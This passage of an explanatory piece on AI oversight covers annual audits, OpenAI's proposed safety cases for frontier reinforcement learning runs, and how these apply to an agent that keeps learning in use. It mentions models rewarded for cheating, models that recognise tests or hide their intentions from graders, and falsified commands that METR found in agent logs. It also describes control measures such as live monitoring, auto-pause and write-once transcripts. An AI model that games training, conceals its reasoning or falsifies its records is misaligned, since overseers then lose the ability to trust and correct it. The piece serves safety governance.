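Illinois SB 315 schedules annual audits starting in 2028. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, an agent could go through about 1,750 versions between audits. An annual audit of such a system would be more useful if it examined how the company makes and checks updates.

### Safety cases for training runs

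*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. When an agent learns in use, both the agent and its context can change after the company makes the argument.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea before deployment, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

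According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI thinks developers should show that they have cleaned their training data and made sure the training run doesn't reward cheating. They should track whether the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model from the run, monitor the run live, and be able to pause it automatically.

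Transcripts should be kept where nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage. This is important because METR found falsified commands in the Hugging Face logs. Such storage protects a record from later edits, but an agent that falsifies an entry while writing it would leave a permanent false record.

thezvi thinks that full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice, but doesn't know whether it would be enough. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI says that these requirements slow down its releases.

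These stages assume that training mostly ends before public use begins, and the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Composer trains on what its users do, so it is in training and deployment at once, and cutting it off from the outside world would end the learning. Nobody could write a new safety case every five hours, but a company could argue that its update procedure is safe by showing which parts of the agent may change, how far they may move from the last audited version, and how quickly someone can restore that version. The hardest claim to support would be that the checks on each update can detect new kinds of harmful change.
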